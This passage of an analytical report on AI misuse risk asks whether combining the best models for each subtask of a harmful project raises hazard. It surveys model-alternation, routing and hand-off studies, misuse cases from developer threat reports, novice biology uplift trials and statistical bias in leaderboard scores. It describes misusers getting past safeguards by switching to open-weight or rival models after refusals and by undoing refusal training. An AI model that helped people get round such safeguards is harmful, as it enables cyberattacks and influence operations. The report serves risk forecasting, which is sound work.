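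Refusals have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In BountyBench, o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI and 0.37% in the custom program, so refusals depend on the product as well as the training. Six of the eight agents refused rarely or never, so the two Codex agents' scores understate their capability by more than the others' do.

Open weights reduce the difference between underlying and accessible capability. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can undo much of the refusal training. AISI found that safeguards hardly affected its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. An open model can therefore have less underlying capability than a closed one on every subtask and still be the best accessible model for some of them.

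An invented example shows how this affects the composite. Model P is a strong closed model that helps freely with subtask 1, which looks like ordinary programming, but refuses most requests for subtask 2. Model Q is weaker and has open weights.

| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, safeguards off | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
| Model P, public version | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Model Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% |
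| Composite, safeguards off | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
| Composite, public versions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% |

With safeguards off, P leads on both subtasks and Q adds nothing. For public users, P leads on one subtask and Q on the other, and the composite succeeds far more often than either model alone. The safeguards work, lowering the best achievable success rate from 81% to 54%, but they also create a composite lead that would not show up in a comparison of underlying capability. If the hazard threshold is 50%, only the composite crosses it for public users.

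So the finding that one model usually leads throughout the chain is mostly about underlying capability. It can't rule out that, among the models people can actually use, a combination would outperform any single one. A forecaster needs separate estimates for underlying capability and for usable models. In July AISI put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Help Net Security reports that in December Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months, said open models would probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. AISI had been more cautious in July, warning that the narrower gap didn't predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

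## What happens when models are combined in tests

The composite's score is based on the assumption that models work as well from each other's output as they did in separate tests. Several experiments are relevant to this assumption, but most used ordinary programming and reasoning tasks instead of attacks.

Engineers can combine models by assigning each whole subtask to one model, alternating models within a task, or having several models finish the same task and choosing among the answers. Only assigning whole subtasks directly builds the composite. Gains from alternating or choosing show that the models have different strengths, but a composite might not produce the same gains.

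### Alternating models within one task

XBOW, a company that sells an automated security tester, ran the best-known experiment. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes the test challenges, which XBOW built itself, partly from open-source projects. An AI agent gets part of a website and the kind of flaw to look for, and has 80 steps to prove the flaw exists. XBOW picked either Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 or Google's Gemini 2.5 at random for each step. Both models worked from the same transcript, with no sign that another model had written part of it.

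The table gives the share of challenges on which at least one of two runs succeeded:

| Two runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 both times | 46.4% |
| Sonnet 4.0 both times | 57.5% |
| One run of each | 57.2% |
| Models alternating within both runs | 68.8% |

One run of each model did no better than two runs of Sonnet, even though the models were good at quite different challenges (the rank correlation between their success rates on individual challenges was 0.46).

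The table also allows a rough estimate of how much the two models' success rates differed on each challenge. If Sonnet succeeds at a challenge with probability p and Gemini with probability q, and the runs are independent, then one run of each beats the average of the two same-model pairs by (p − q)² ÷ 2. Across all the challenges, this difference was 5.25 points, so p and q typically differed by about 32 points. Despite this large gap, giving Gemini the second run lost as much on some challenges as it gained on others, because Gemini was weaker overall.

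Alternating between the two models, however, gained 11.3 points over Sonnet. Ziegler's explanation is that solving a challenge takes several good ideas, some of which come more easily to one model and some to the other. A single run that uses both models can find all of them.

All these challenges test the same subtask, for which the composite would use Sonnet alone and score 57.5%. Alternating the models scored higher. The composite can therefore understate what people can do as well as overstate it, because models can complement each other within a subtask.

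XBOW has a commercial interest in the result, and the table gives no margins of error, but Ziegler published the data so that others could check it. The gain did not appear when XBOW alternated two Anthropic models, such as Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.0, and the pair performed at the average of the two. Including a model far weaker than its partner could make the result worse.

The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, tried random alternation on 50 tasks with a very simple agent:

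| Models | Solved together | Solved by each alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32, 33 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 32, 33, 29 |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32, 29 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | 31 | 32, 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 20 | 32, 16 |

Only the combination of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 scored higher than its best member. The other combinations scored near or slightly below their members' average, and adding Gemini to the successful pair lowered its score to that of Sonnet alone.

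Fifty tasks are too few to establish much, though. A score of 39 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 65% to 87%, and a score of 33 with about 52% to 78%. The comparison is somewhat more precise than those ranges suggest because every agent faced the same tasks. But if the pair solved eight tasks that Sonnet missed and failed two that Sonnet solved, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, and trying five combinations made such a result more likely. The bad results are just as uncertain, so the drop from 39 to 33 doesn't show that Gemini did any harm.

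The team then had GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 take strict turns on the full set of 500 tasks. The pair solved 333, or 66.6%, again more than either model alone. This is better evidence that the gain is real, but the gain was probably small. Sonnet had solved 66% of the 50 tasks, which the team describes as only slightly easier than the full set, so its score on all 500 can't have been far below 66.6%.

*Alloyed agents* (Spurrier, 2025) reports a larger gain for the same two models at Engine, which sells a coding agent. On about 500 customers' tasks, customers accepted the alternating agent's code over 15 percentage points more often than code from either model alone. However, Engine randomised only the default model. Customers could switch to another, for example after a failure, so the groups of tasks weren't equivalent.

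In all three tests, the successful pairs combined models from different developers that were fairly close in overall ability. These results give little reason to expect a gain when one model is well ahead of the rest, as Claude Mythos Preview was on AISI's simulated attacks in May.

### Choosing a model for each question

Researchers have much more data on routers, programs that pick a model for each question before any model answers. They usually compare a router with a perfect chooser, a hypothetical system that gets a question right whenever at least one model does.

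Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, also calculated the score from using the best model for each whole test, which is the composite's equivalent. They did this for 13 large models on ten tests and for 20 small models on 15 tests:

| Average score | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Best router | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Best model for each test | 69.2 | 73.1 |
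| Perfect chooser for each question | 85.7 | 91.6 |

The best routers achieved only 13% and 17% of the perfect chooser's gain over the best single model, but about four-fifths of the gain from using the best model for each test. So routers are reasonably good at the choices a composite needs, such as which model to use for mathematics and which for programming, but bad at predicting which model will get a particular hard question right. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models could answer, two of the leading routers picked a correct model less than a quarter of the time.

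A router can do worse than a single model. OpenRouter's commercial router averaged 49.7 on nine of the tests, while GPT-5, one of the models it could pick, averaged 65.6 on the same nine.

For the large models, the average gain of 3.2 points could make a larger relative difference in a project that depends on a chain of tasks. As an illustration, if a project required success on all ten tests and the tests were independent, GPT-5, the best single model, would complete it 0.48% of the time and the composite 1.27%, which is 2.6 times as often. The composite's advantage comes entirely from the three tests on which GPT-5 did not lead.

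Most of the composite's advantage across the ten tests comes from one test, a version of SWE-bench on which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35.3% and GPT-5 scored 16.7%. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the SWE-bench team's own test, where the two models solved 33 and 32 of 50 tasks, respectively. GPT-5's low score probably reflects how Li and colleagues ran the benchmark. If the two models had tied on it, the composite's advantage across the ten tests would have been only 1.2 times.

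### How much of the perfect chooser's score is luck

The perfect chooser's score overstates what a combination could achieve, because it counts lucky guesses. If eight models guess at random on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 90% of the time. No real chooser could match that score, since nothing about the question shows which guess is correct.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) makes this distinction with eight small models on four benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the best model scored 60.7%, while at least one model was right on 91.3% of the questions. Across the four benchmarks, the perfect chooser's advantage ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the best usable router gained between 7.5% and 14.4% of it. Li and colleagues found similar shares with different models. Shihab and colleagues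 also tested eleven selection rules fixed in advance, and couldn't rule out that the best rule was no better than always using one model.

Their results don't show that the rest of the advantage is luck, because a better router might find information in the questions that these routers missed. Repeating each question separates luck from ability more directly, since a model that is really better at a question will tend to get it right again.

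In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. They found that lucky answers can inflate the measured accuracy of a perfect chooser, which picks the best model for each question, by up to 8.7%. After they corrected for this, the perfect chooser averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of long computer tasks, the perfect chooser scored 49.0% and the best single model scored 40.8%.

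This leaves 6.4 points from choosing question by question, compared with 16.5 points for the large models that Li and colleagues tested. Luck explains only some of the gap, because the models and tests also differ. Many of the researchers work at Martian, a company that sells model routing and benefits if the remaining advantage looks large. Their headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, also requires several attempts by every model and a free judge that never makes a mistake.

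A forecast depends on which of these maximums it uses. Existing routers can come close to the score obtained by using the best model for each subtask. The score is much higher if a question counts as solved whenever any model has solved it, but nobody has come close to achieving that score.

### Taking over another model's work

Routers mostly handle separate questions, so they avoid the hardest part of building a composite, which is getting each model to continue from the previous model's output, as a threat chain requires. Losses at these hand-offs are part of integration friction, which is everything lost or spent in choosing, accessing and combining several models.

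Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured what happens when a different model takes over in the middle of a programming task. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model received the full record of the work so far and any files that the first model had edited. The researchers made the change at seven different points and averaged the results:

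| Change of model | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The scores for a model working alone vary between rows because Ganz and colleagues counted only tasks still unfinished when the change came.

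Bringing in the stronger model partway through recovered less than half of the difference between the weaker and stronger models, 47% for Claude and 36% for GPT. Opus solved 13% fewer tasks than it would have if it had worked on them from the beginning, and Sol solved 19% fewer. In the earlier example with three developers' models, a 7% loss at each of two hand-offs was enough to bring the composite below the threshold.

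A composite would probably lose less than this. Ganz and colleagues interrupted the weaker model partway through a problem, when it might already have been on the wrong track, whereas a composite would pass on a finished subtask from the model best at it. Switching in the other direction suggests that good earlier work helps. When Luna, the weaker model, took over from Sol, it recovered 79% of the difference, although Sol had already done some of the difficult work.

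The loss also depends on what the new model receives. When Ganz and colleagues removed the record but kept the edited files, the share of the difference recovered rose from 36% to 84% for Sol and from 47% to 64% for Opus. It fell for the weaker models, from 79% to 53% for Luna and from 50% to 28% for Haiku. The record apparently misleads a stronger model taking over from a weaker one but helps a weaker model taking over from a stronger one.

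The loss also depends on the type of task. When Sol took over web research from Luna, it recovered 96% of the difference, perhaps because pages one model finds are just as useful to another. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the loss measured on programming tasks applies to every stage of a chain.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) use the title phrase for the extra work a new agent has to do when it gets too little information about what the previous agent did. The new agent may inspect the same files again, repeat tests, undo something that worked or misunderstand what the first agent intended. This can add time and cost even when the new agent eventually succeeds, so a benchmark that reports only success rates would miss it.

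Both pairs that Ganz and colleagues tested came from a single developer, but the composite needs hand-offs between developers. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested such hand-offs in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, using nine models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One model handled all but the last turn of a conversation, then a second model took over. The researchers compared the result with the second model's performance when it handled the whole conversation itself.

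On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching from one model to another changed success rates by between −8 and +13 percentage points, depending on which two models were used and which came first. The effect was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 ordered pairs, when chance alone would produce about four.

The large gains came when weaker models took over from stronger ones, as when GPT-5 nano gained 13 points after taking over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for strong models are more relevant to a composite. Sonnet 4.5 did worse when it took over from each of the other eight models, by 2.4 points on average, although none of those losses was significant on its own. GPT-5.2 lost nothing on average.

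These losses are much smaller than those Ganz and colleagues found, even though the models came from different developers. But taking over the last turn of a short conversation is far easier than continuing a long project. Together, the two studies suggest that a change of developer matters less than how much unfinished, possibly mistaken work the new model takes over.

### Systems built for competitions

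The largest gain over a single model comes from a system built to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which combines models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. It produces up to 29 candidate answers to a puzzle, some by reasoning in text, some from images and some by writing code. Three runs of a judge model then compare the reasoning behind all the candidates, and the system submits the two highest-rated answers.

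ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured the system's score on non-public puzzles at 72.9%, against 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model at the time. Besides mixing models, the system made many more attempts, used several formats and judged the answers, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. A system using only one developer's models could do most of that, so mixing models added at most 18.7 points and may have added much less.

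Choosing among finished answers is much easier for some subtasks than for others. On the public puzzles, the judges' choices solved seven more than a majority vote would have, because sometimes only a few candidates gave the correct answer. XBOW didn't need a judge, since a working demonstration of a flaw proves that the flaw exists. Choosing can't help when no candidate is right, as on one public puzzle where all 29 candidates were wrong and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 also failed.

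The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, comes closer to a chain of security subtasks. Teams built systems that had to find flaws in open-source software, prove they were real and repair them, all without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code and results of the seven finalists. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team had $50,000 for AI models and $85,000 for computing. The scored projects contained 63 known flaws.

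Five of the seven systems used software that can send requests to several developers' models. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined as many independent methods as possible, including eight repair agents with different strategies. Trail of Bits finished second while avoiding the most powerful reasoning models. It divided the work into small, well-defined steps that it thought mid-level models could handle. Lacrosse, which ran different models in parallel or as backups for each other, finished last.

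The competition shows that skilled teams can make several models work together for days without supervision. It can't show how much combining models helped, because the teams also differed in their conventional testing tools, their engineering and how they divided the work. Even the winner's success may have come more from its variety of methods than from its variety of models.

Researchers could directly estimate how much of the composite's advantage remains in practice by running a finalist's system twice on the same set of flaws, first with one model in every role and then with the best model for each role. Forecasters could then compare the measured gain with the one calculated from each model's separate scores. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system, the finalists had to release their systems as open source, so the software for such a test already exists.

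## Whether real misusers can assemble the composite

The people who got several models to work together in tests were mostly engineers and researchers. They usually had a quick way to check results, and they could spend weeks building software. Someone who wants to do harm may have neither advantage. If combining models takes too much effort or skill, the composite could reach the hazard threshold in theory well before any misuser could build it.

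### What it costs to combine models

To get access, a misuser needs an account with each developer, a way to pay and some luck in keeping the account. Open-weight models need no account, but running a large one takes powerful computers. The strongest models can be the hardest to get. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That was a case of distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic can only report the misuse it found, but a forecaster who includes Mythos-class models in a misuser's composite is probably assuming too much.

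Having several models is of little use to a misuser who doesn't know which is best at each subtask. In the earlier example with three models, Model A alone completes the chain 18% of the time, and using the best model for each subtask raises this to 57.6%. A misuser who picks one of the three at random for each subtask succeeds 19% of the time, so nearly all of the composite's advantage comes from knowing which model to use. Choosing correctly for two subtasks and at random for the third gives about 40%.

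Public leaderboards help a misuser choose a model for ordinary skills, but a harmful subtask may have no public test that resembles it. The misuser then has to try the models and compare. If one model succeeds 80% of the time and another 50%, trying each once gives the same result half the time and makes the worse model look better one time in ten. Repeated tries solve this if the misuser can tell whether a try worked. Broken code often fails at once, but a bad plan can be hard to recognize until the whole project fails.

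At each hand-off, the user has to explain the earlier work to the next model and convert the output into a format that model can use. Converting formats is mostly a programming job that someone does once, but the user has to explain the work every time. The programming tests suggest that this is hard to do well, since stronger models often did better when they didn't see the weaker model's record.

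The user also has to notice mistakes before passing them on. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) asked people with little biology training to answer difficult biology questions and rate their confidence. Participants who had AI models and claimed to be 100% confident scored only about 45% on average. People this overconfident will often give a wrong result to the next model. When they find the mistake, they have to redo the failed subtask and everything they built on it.

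| Cost | When a misuser pays it |
|---|---|
| Getting access to each model | Once, and again after losing an account |
| Learning which model is best at each subtask | Once, and again when developers release new models |
| Making tools and file formats work together | Mostly once |
| Explaining earlier work to the next model | At every hand-off |
| Checking for inherited mistakes | At every hand-off |
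| Redoing failed work | After every serious mistake |

"Once" is optimistic for the second row, because OpenAI replaced Anthropic in the top place on AISI's simulated attack between May and July 2026. A misuser who learned in spring which developer led would have had outdated information by summer.

The one-off work of finding, accessing and connecting models matters less to a group that repeats the same kind of project. Suppose an attempt takes 10 hours with one model, and each of two hand-offs adds 2 hours. Model A alone needs an average of 5.6 attempts per success, or 56 hours. The composite needs 1.7 attempts of 14 hours each, or 24 hours. Combining the models saves time on the first success only if the setup takes less than about 31 hours. Each later success saves the full 31 hours.

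A misuser who needs only one success can more simply keep trying with the same model. Five independent attempts with Model A give a 63% chance of at least one success, slightly more than a single attempt with the composite. This works if A doesn't fail for the same reason each time and a failed attempt doesn't prevent another, for example by alerting the victim or using up scarce materials. The composite is therefore most useful to people who get few attempts, who also have the fewest chances to learn which model is best.

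### Stages that depend on people and materials

Some parts of a project hardly depend on the choice of model. If the three-model example had a fourth subtask, such as skilled manual work, at which the misuser succeeds 10% of the time with any model, the composite would complete the chain 5.8% of the time and Model A 1.8%. The composite would still be 3.2 times as likely to succeed, but the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to four, and both would be far below a 50% threshold.

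In influence operations, the scarce resource is often an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a Russia-linked group that used ChatGPT to write social media posts in batches. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to the popularity of the accounts that published them. Since the same model wrote both kinds of post, a better model would probably have done little for the accounts with few followers.

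The February report also describes a romance scam that OpenAI thinks was defrauding hundreds of people a month, very probably from Cambodia. The scammers had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the work. They combined ChatGPT with an automated chatbot, and staff took over conversations as the scam progressed. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising did much to bring in victims. The operation depended on staff, payment channels and advertising. It seems to have caused serious harm without needing the best model from each developer.

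Organised groups have one advantage in building a composite, because they already divide their work. In 2025 OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each concentrated on one kind of technical task. If different people do different subtasks, each can use a different model without anyone designing a combined system. They still have to explain their work to each other, as they did before they used AI.

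### What the companies have seen

Some groups use more than one developer's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company was increasingly banning groups that appeared to do this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes another example, which Google found. The table lists the clearest cases.

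| Group | AI tools | Broad use | What the company could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation, probably Russian | ChatGPT and apparently other models | Writing prompts for videos | OpenAI inferred the other models from the prompts |
| Chinese-language phishing group | ChatGPT, possibly DeepSeek | Writing messages and code, and looking into automation | OpenAI couldn't confirm that the automation went ahead |
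| Influence group that OpenAI calls "A2Z" | ChatGPT and Claude | Influence operations | OpenAI and Anthropic had each disrupted the same group |
| Influence campaigns linked to Chinese police | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen | Editing status reports and running campaigns | OpenAI found posts with very little engagement |
| China-linked hacking group | Gemini and other AI tools | Research on people and organisations | Google saw no direct targeting as a result |

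Of these cases, the video prompts most resemble a composite, since a language model apparently wrote text for a model with a different ability. This is also about the easiest kind of hand-off, because the second model needs only a short piece of text and the user can see at once whether the video is any good.

The A2Z case may not involve combining models. OpenAI disrupted the group in 2024, and Anthropic exposed one of its operations in 2025. The group may have simply moved from one company to the other after losing its accounts, without ever using both developers' models at the same time. Moving like this weakens the effect of a ban but gives the group no ability that its new model lacks.

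The group in the Chinese case apparently chose its models partly for a different reason, which was whether they would refuse its requests. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own computers. Because refusals apparently influenced the choice of models, the case is evidence about accessible capability and only weak evidence about which model was best at each stage.

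OpenAI found little evidence that the campaign achieved much. None of the videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views by late November, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI thinks it probably found only part of the activity. Even so, a well-staffed group with access to several developers' models got almost no visible response, which fits the idea that its main problem was the lack of an audience rather than a lack of AI.

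None of the five cases shows that a second developer's model let a group complete a stage where it would otherwise have failed. OpenAI found in October 2025 that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, and it had no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. The cases do show that organised groups can use several models, but not how much those groups gained by doing so.

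### Why the reports can't give a rate

Each company sees mainly what people do on its own service. An OpenAI investigator can read a user's request for help with DeepSeek, but can't see what the user then did with DeepSeek. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer sees how they use it.

Counting only the groups that both companies catch can greatly understate how many use both companies' models. Suppose that, of 100 malicious groups, 40 use the models of both Company X and Company Y, 30 use only X's and 30 use only Y's. Each company independently catches 30% of the groups on its service. Together they catch about 38 groups, but only about four are caught by both. Someone who counted this overlap would conclude that 9% of groups use both companies' models, when the true figure is 40%. The companies would also have to recognise that they had caught the same people.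 OpenAI managed this in the A2Z case only because Anthropic had published the details.

Companies' preference for writing about unusual cases can bias the picture in the other direction. The American radio station WDBO quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it has found. If investigators consider combining models novel, reports will overrepresent such cases.

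Larger datasets have the same limitation. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that had misused its models and counted 13,873 observations of malicious activity. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware, while 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. The second figure could be low for at least three reasons: most attackers never got that far, did that stage without AI, or used another company's model. The third would be evidence for the composite, but Anthropic's data can't distinguish it from the other two. Mishcon de Reya adds that more capable attackers may choose open or rival models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the groups best able to build a composite may be the least likely to appear in the data.

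Google has a somewhat wider view. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on activity in Gemini, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates break-ins for clients. A newer edition, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, also covers misuse of non-Google tools. Investigators who start from a break-in can find attacks that used any developer's model, or none. But they often can't tell from the files attackers leave behind which model helped write them, let alone whether two models did.

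A forecaster can use the reports as proof that some groups use several models, but not to estimate what share of groups do. To estimate that share, the companies would have to pool their data on malicious accounts and match groups across services, and they would still miss models that people run privately.

### Novices with a free choice of models

Controlled trials avoid the problem of hidden use because the researchers record everything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one run in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using safe substitutes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

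The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, switch whenever they liked and run several at once. They also got new models as the companies released them during the trial. The researchers had picked the three companies for their results on biology benchmarks, provided all the access and arranged for the models to run without safety classifiers. The participants therefore had most of what they needed to assemble a composite and had to do almost nothing to get access.

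AI models didn't measurably help novices finish the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter, raised it to 2.6 times, or had any effect in between. Experts had expected 27% to finish and experienced forecasters 12%, so the tasks were much harder for novices than either group had thought.

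There were some signs of a benefit. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people with AI models than without them reached the step, and 68.8% of those with AI models succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3% of the others. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate harm as well as a large benefit. This estimate shouldn't be multiplied along the chain of tasks. The estimated gain for the core sequence, from the same statistical model, was only 1.32 times, whereas multiplying three gains of 1.42 would nearly triple the chance of finishing. One likely reason for the difference is that a person who is good at one task tends to be good at the others, so the tasks aren't independent.

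Across all participants, OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the tokens, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. These totals don't measure how many individuals switched between companies, since they would look the same if each person had used only one company's models. The trial also had no group limited to one model, so it can't show whether having a choice made any difference.

The study is more informative about the skill a person needs to use a composite. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded an image to a model. On the task that depended most on choosing the right materials, people with AI sent their first request sooner but reached a correct one at about the same rate as people without it. The models often made mistakes, and beginners couldn't recognise them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of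 any single AI model.

Real projects would be harder still, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants didn't have to use one task's result in the next, so the trial left out most of the hand-offs that make a composite difficult. However, newer models have replaced all of those in the trial, and a determined misuser would put in more than four hours of training.

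### Several models on a computer

The study that recorded novices' overconfidence also let participants with AI access choose among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through a single tool. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. Their accuracy more than tripled, from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The published figure of 4.16 times is larger because it is an odds ratio.

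Zhang and colleagues chose this design because people can check one model's answer against another's, which earlier single-model studies had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most popular model but received only 33.5% of the messages. Among participants with AI, 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and 83.1% tried to verify what a model had told them. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini and had to do further research to find out which was right.

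The most important result for the composite is that novices using AI scored lower than models working alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices using AI averaged 25%, while models without human help averaged 49%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the figures were 42% and 60%. These novices would have scored higher by copying one good model's answers. They lost far more by prompting badly or rejecting good answers than they could plausibly have gained by choosing between models.

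On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best single model scored 21%. We would expect this if combining models helped, but there were only 18 questions, and a few participants had found some of them online. The one long project with consecutive parts is more like a threat chain, and AI gave no advantage on it, as participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. That result is also hard to interpret, because everyone received a scientific paper that contained much of what they needed.

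### Whether combining models is getting easier

The one-off effort of combining models is falling fastest. A single tool can already offer several developers' models, as it did in the computer-based study and for most of the finalists in DARPA's cyber competition. An AI agent that can run programs can call another model as it would any other program. It can also write the summary for the next model and convert the files, so each hand-off takes less effort, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

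Attackers also seem to need less skill than before. CyberScoop reads Anthropic's September report as evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage state-backed hackers had over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* attributes the change to cheaper attacks rather than new kinds of attack. Both articles summarize cases selected by one company, so "removed" may be too strong, but it is plausible that the advantage has shrunk.

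This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. An attacker's code usually works or fails within seconds, so a beginner can let an agent keep trying. Growing cells takes days, and a beginner may not know what went wrong. Lack of skill is therefore likely to limit cyberattacks less than biological projects, and a forecaster should allow for less integration friction in cyberattacks. The trials tested people typing questions into 2025 chatbots, so they probably overstate how much skill someone needs to misuse today's agents for computer work. They are better evidence about manual work, which agents have changed much less.

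Easier automation helps misusers build the composite, but it also helps them do everything with the best single model. The evidence that attackers need less skill comes from people misusing one developer's models, and the law firm's summary mentions a state-sponsored group that turned Anthropic's coding agent into an autonomous attack platform. An agent that can manage hand-offs between models can also manage a long project with one model, which gives the misuser less reason to add a second.

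A trial with three groups could measure how much misusers gain from having several models. All three groups would work on harmless tasks. The first would get a single strong model, the second would get several models with no advice, and the third would get several models and be told which does best at each stage. The difference between the first two groups' results would show how much having several models helps people who don't know which is best, and the difference between the last two would show how much they lose by having to guess.

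## Estimating a composite crossing date without overstating it

Even if combining models cost nothing, part of the composite's lead might not be real. A forecaster who builds the composite from published results takes the highest score on each subtask, and the highest of several scores is usually a little too high. The best single model's score is also too high for the same reason, but by less, so the composite's lead looks longer than it is.

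### Luck in the best score

Suppose five models can each complete half of all tasks of some kind, and a benchmark contains 40 such tasks. Each model's score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40), or 7.9 percentage points. The highest of five independent scores is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is about 59%, even though the models are equally good.

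If a threat chain has three subtasks and each has a benchmark like this, multiplying the best scores gives about 21%, while the true chance of completing the chain is 12.5%. If success rates double every six months, as in the earlier examples, the composite's estimated crossing date is more than four months too early.

Luck inflates the best single model's calculated score less than the composite's, because a model that is lucky on one benchmark is often unlucky on another. An error of 7.9 points on a score of 50% amounts to a spread of about 0.16 in log scores. With nine subtasks, the earlier formula converts this spread into an apparent advantage of about three times over the best single model, or a lead of about nine months, all of which is noise because the five models are identical. The main example for that formula assumed a real spread of 0.2, so chance on 40-task benchmarks can produce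 nearly as long a lead as real specialisation would.

The effect also appears on real leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, where two leaders were tied at 79.2%. They estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

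SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which keeps the error small. Models also tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so if a benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, every model's score rises and this doesn't help one model overtake another. In the example with five equal models, a correlation of 0.5 between their results on each task would lower the expected best score from 59% to about 56.5%. Xu and colleagues allow for this correlation by drawing random samples of the tasks and re-ranking all the models on each one.

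A forecaster who waits for the first result above a threshold has a similar problem, even with only one model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the error for a candidate whose true value is one standard error below the pass mark. If the candidate passes, its measured value is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. On a 40-task benchmark with a threshold of 50%, a model that truly succeeds 42% of the time would score about 54% on average when it passed. Testing more models on more subtasks creates more chances for a false pass.

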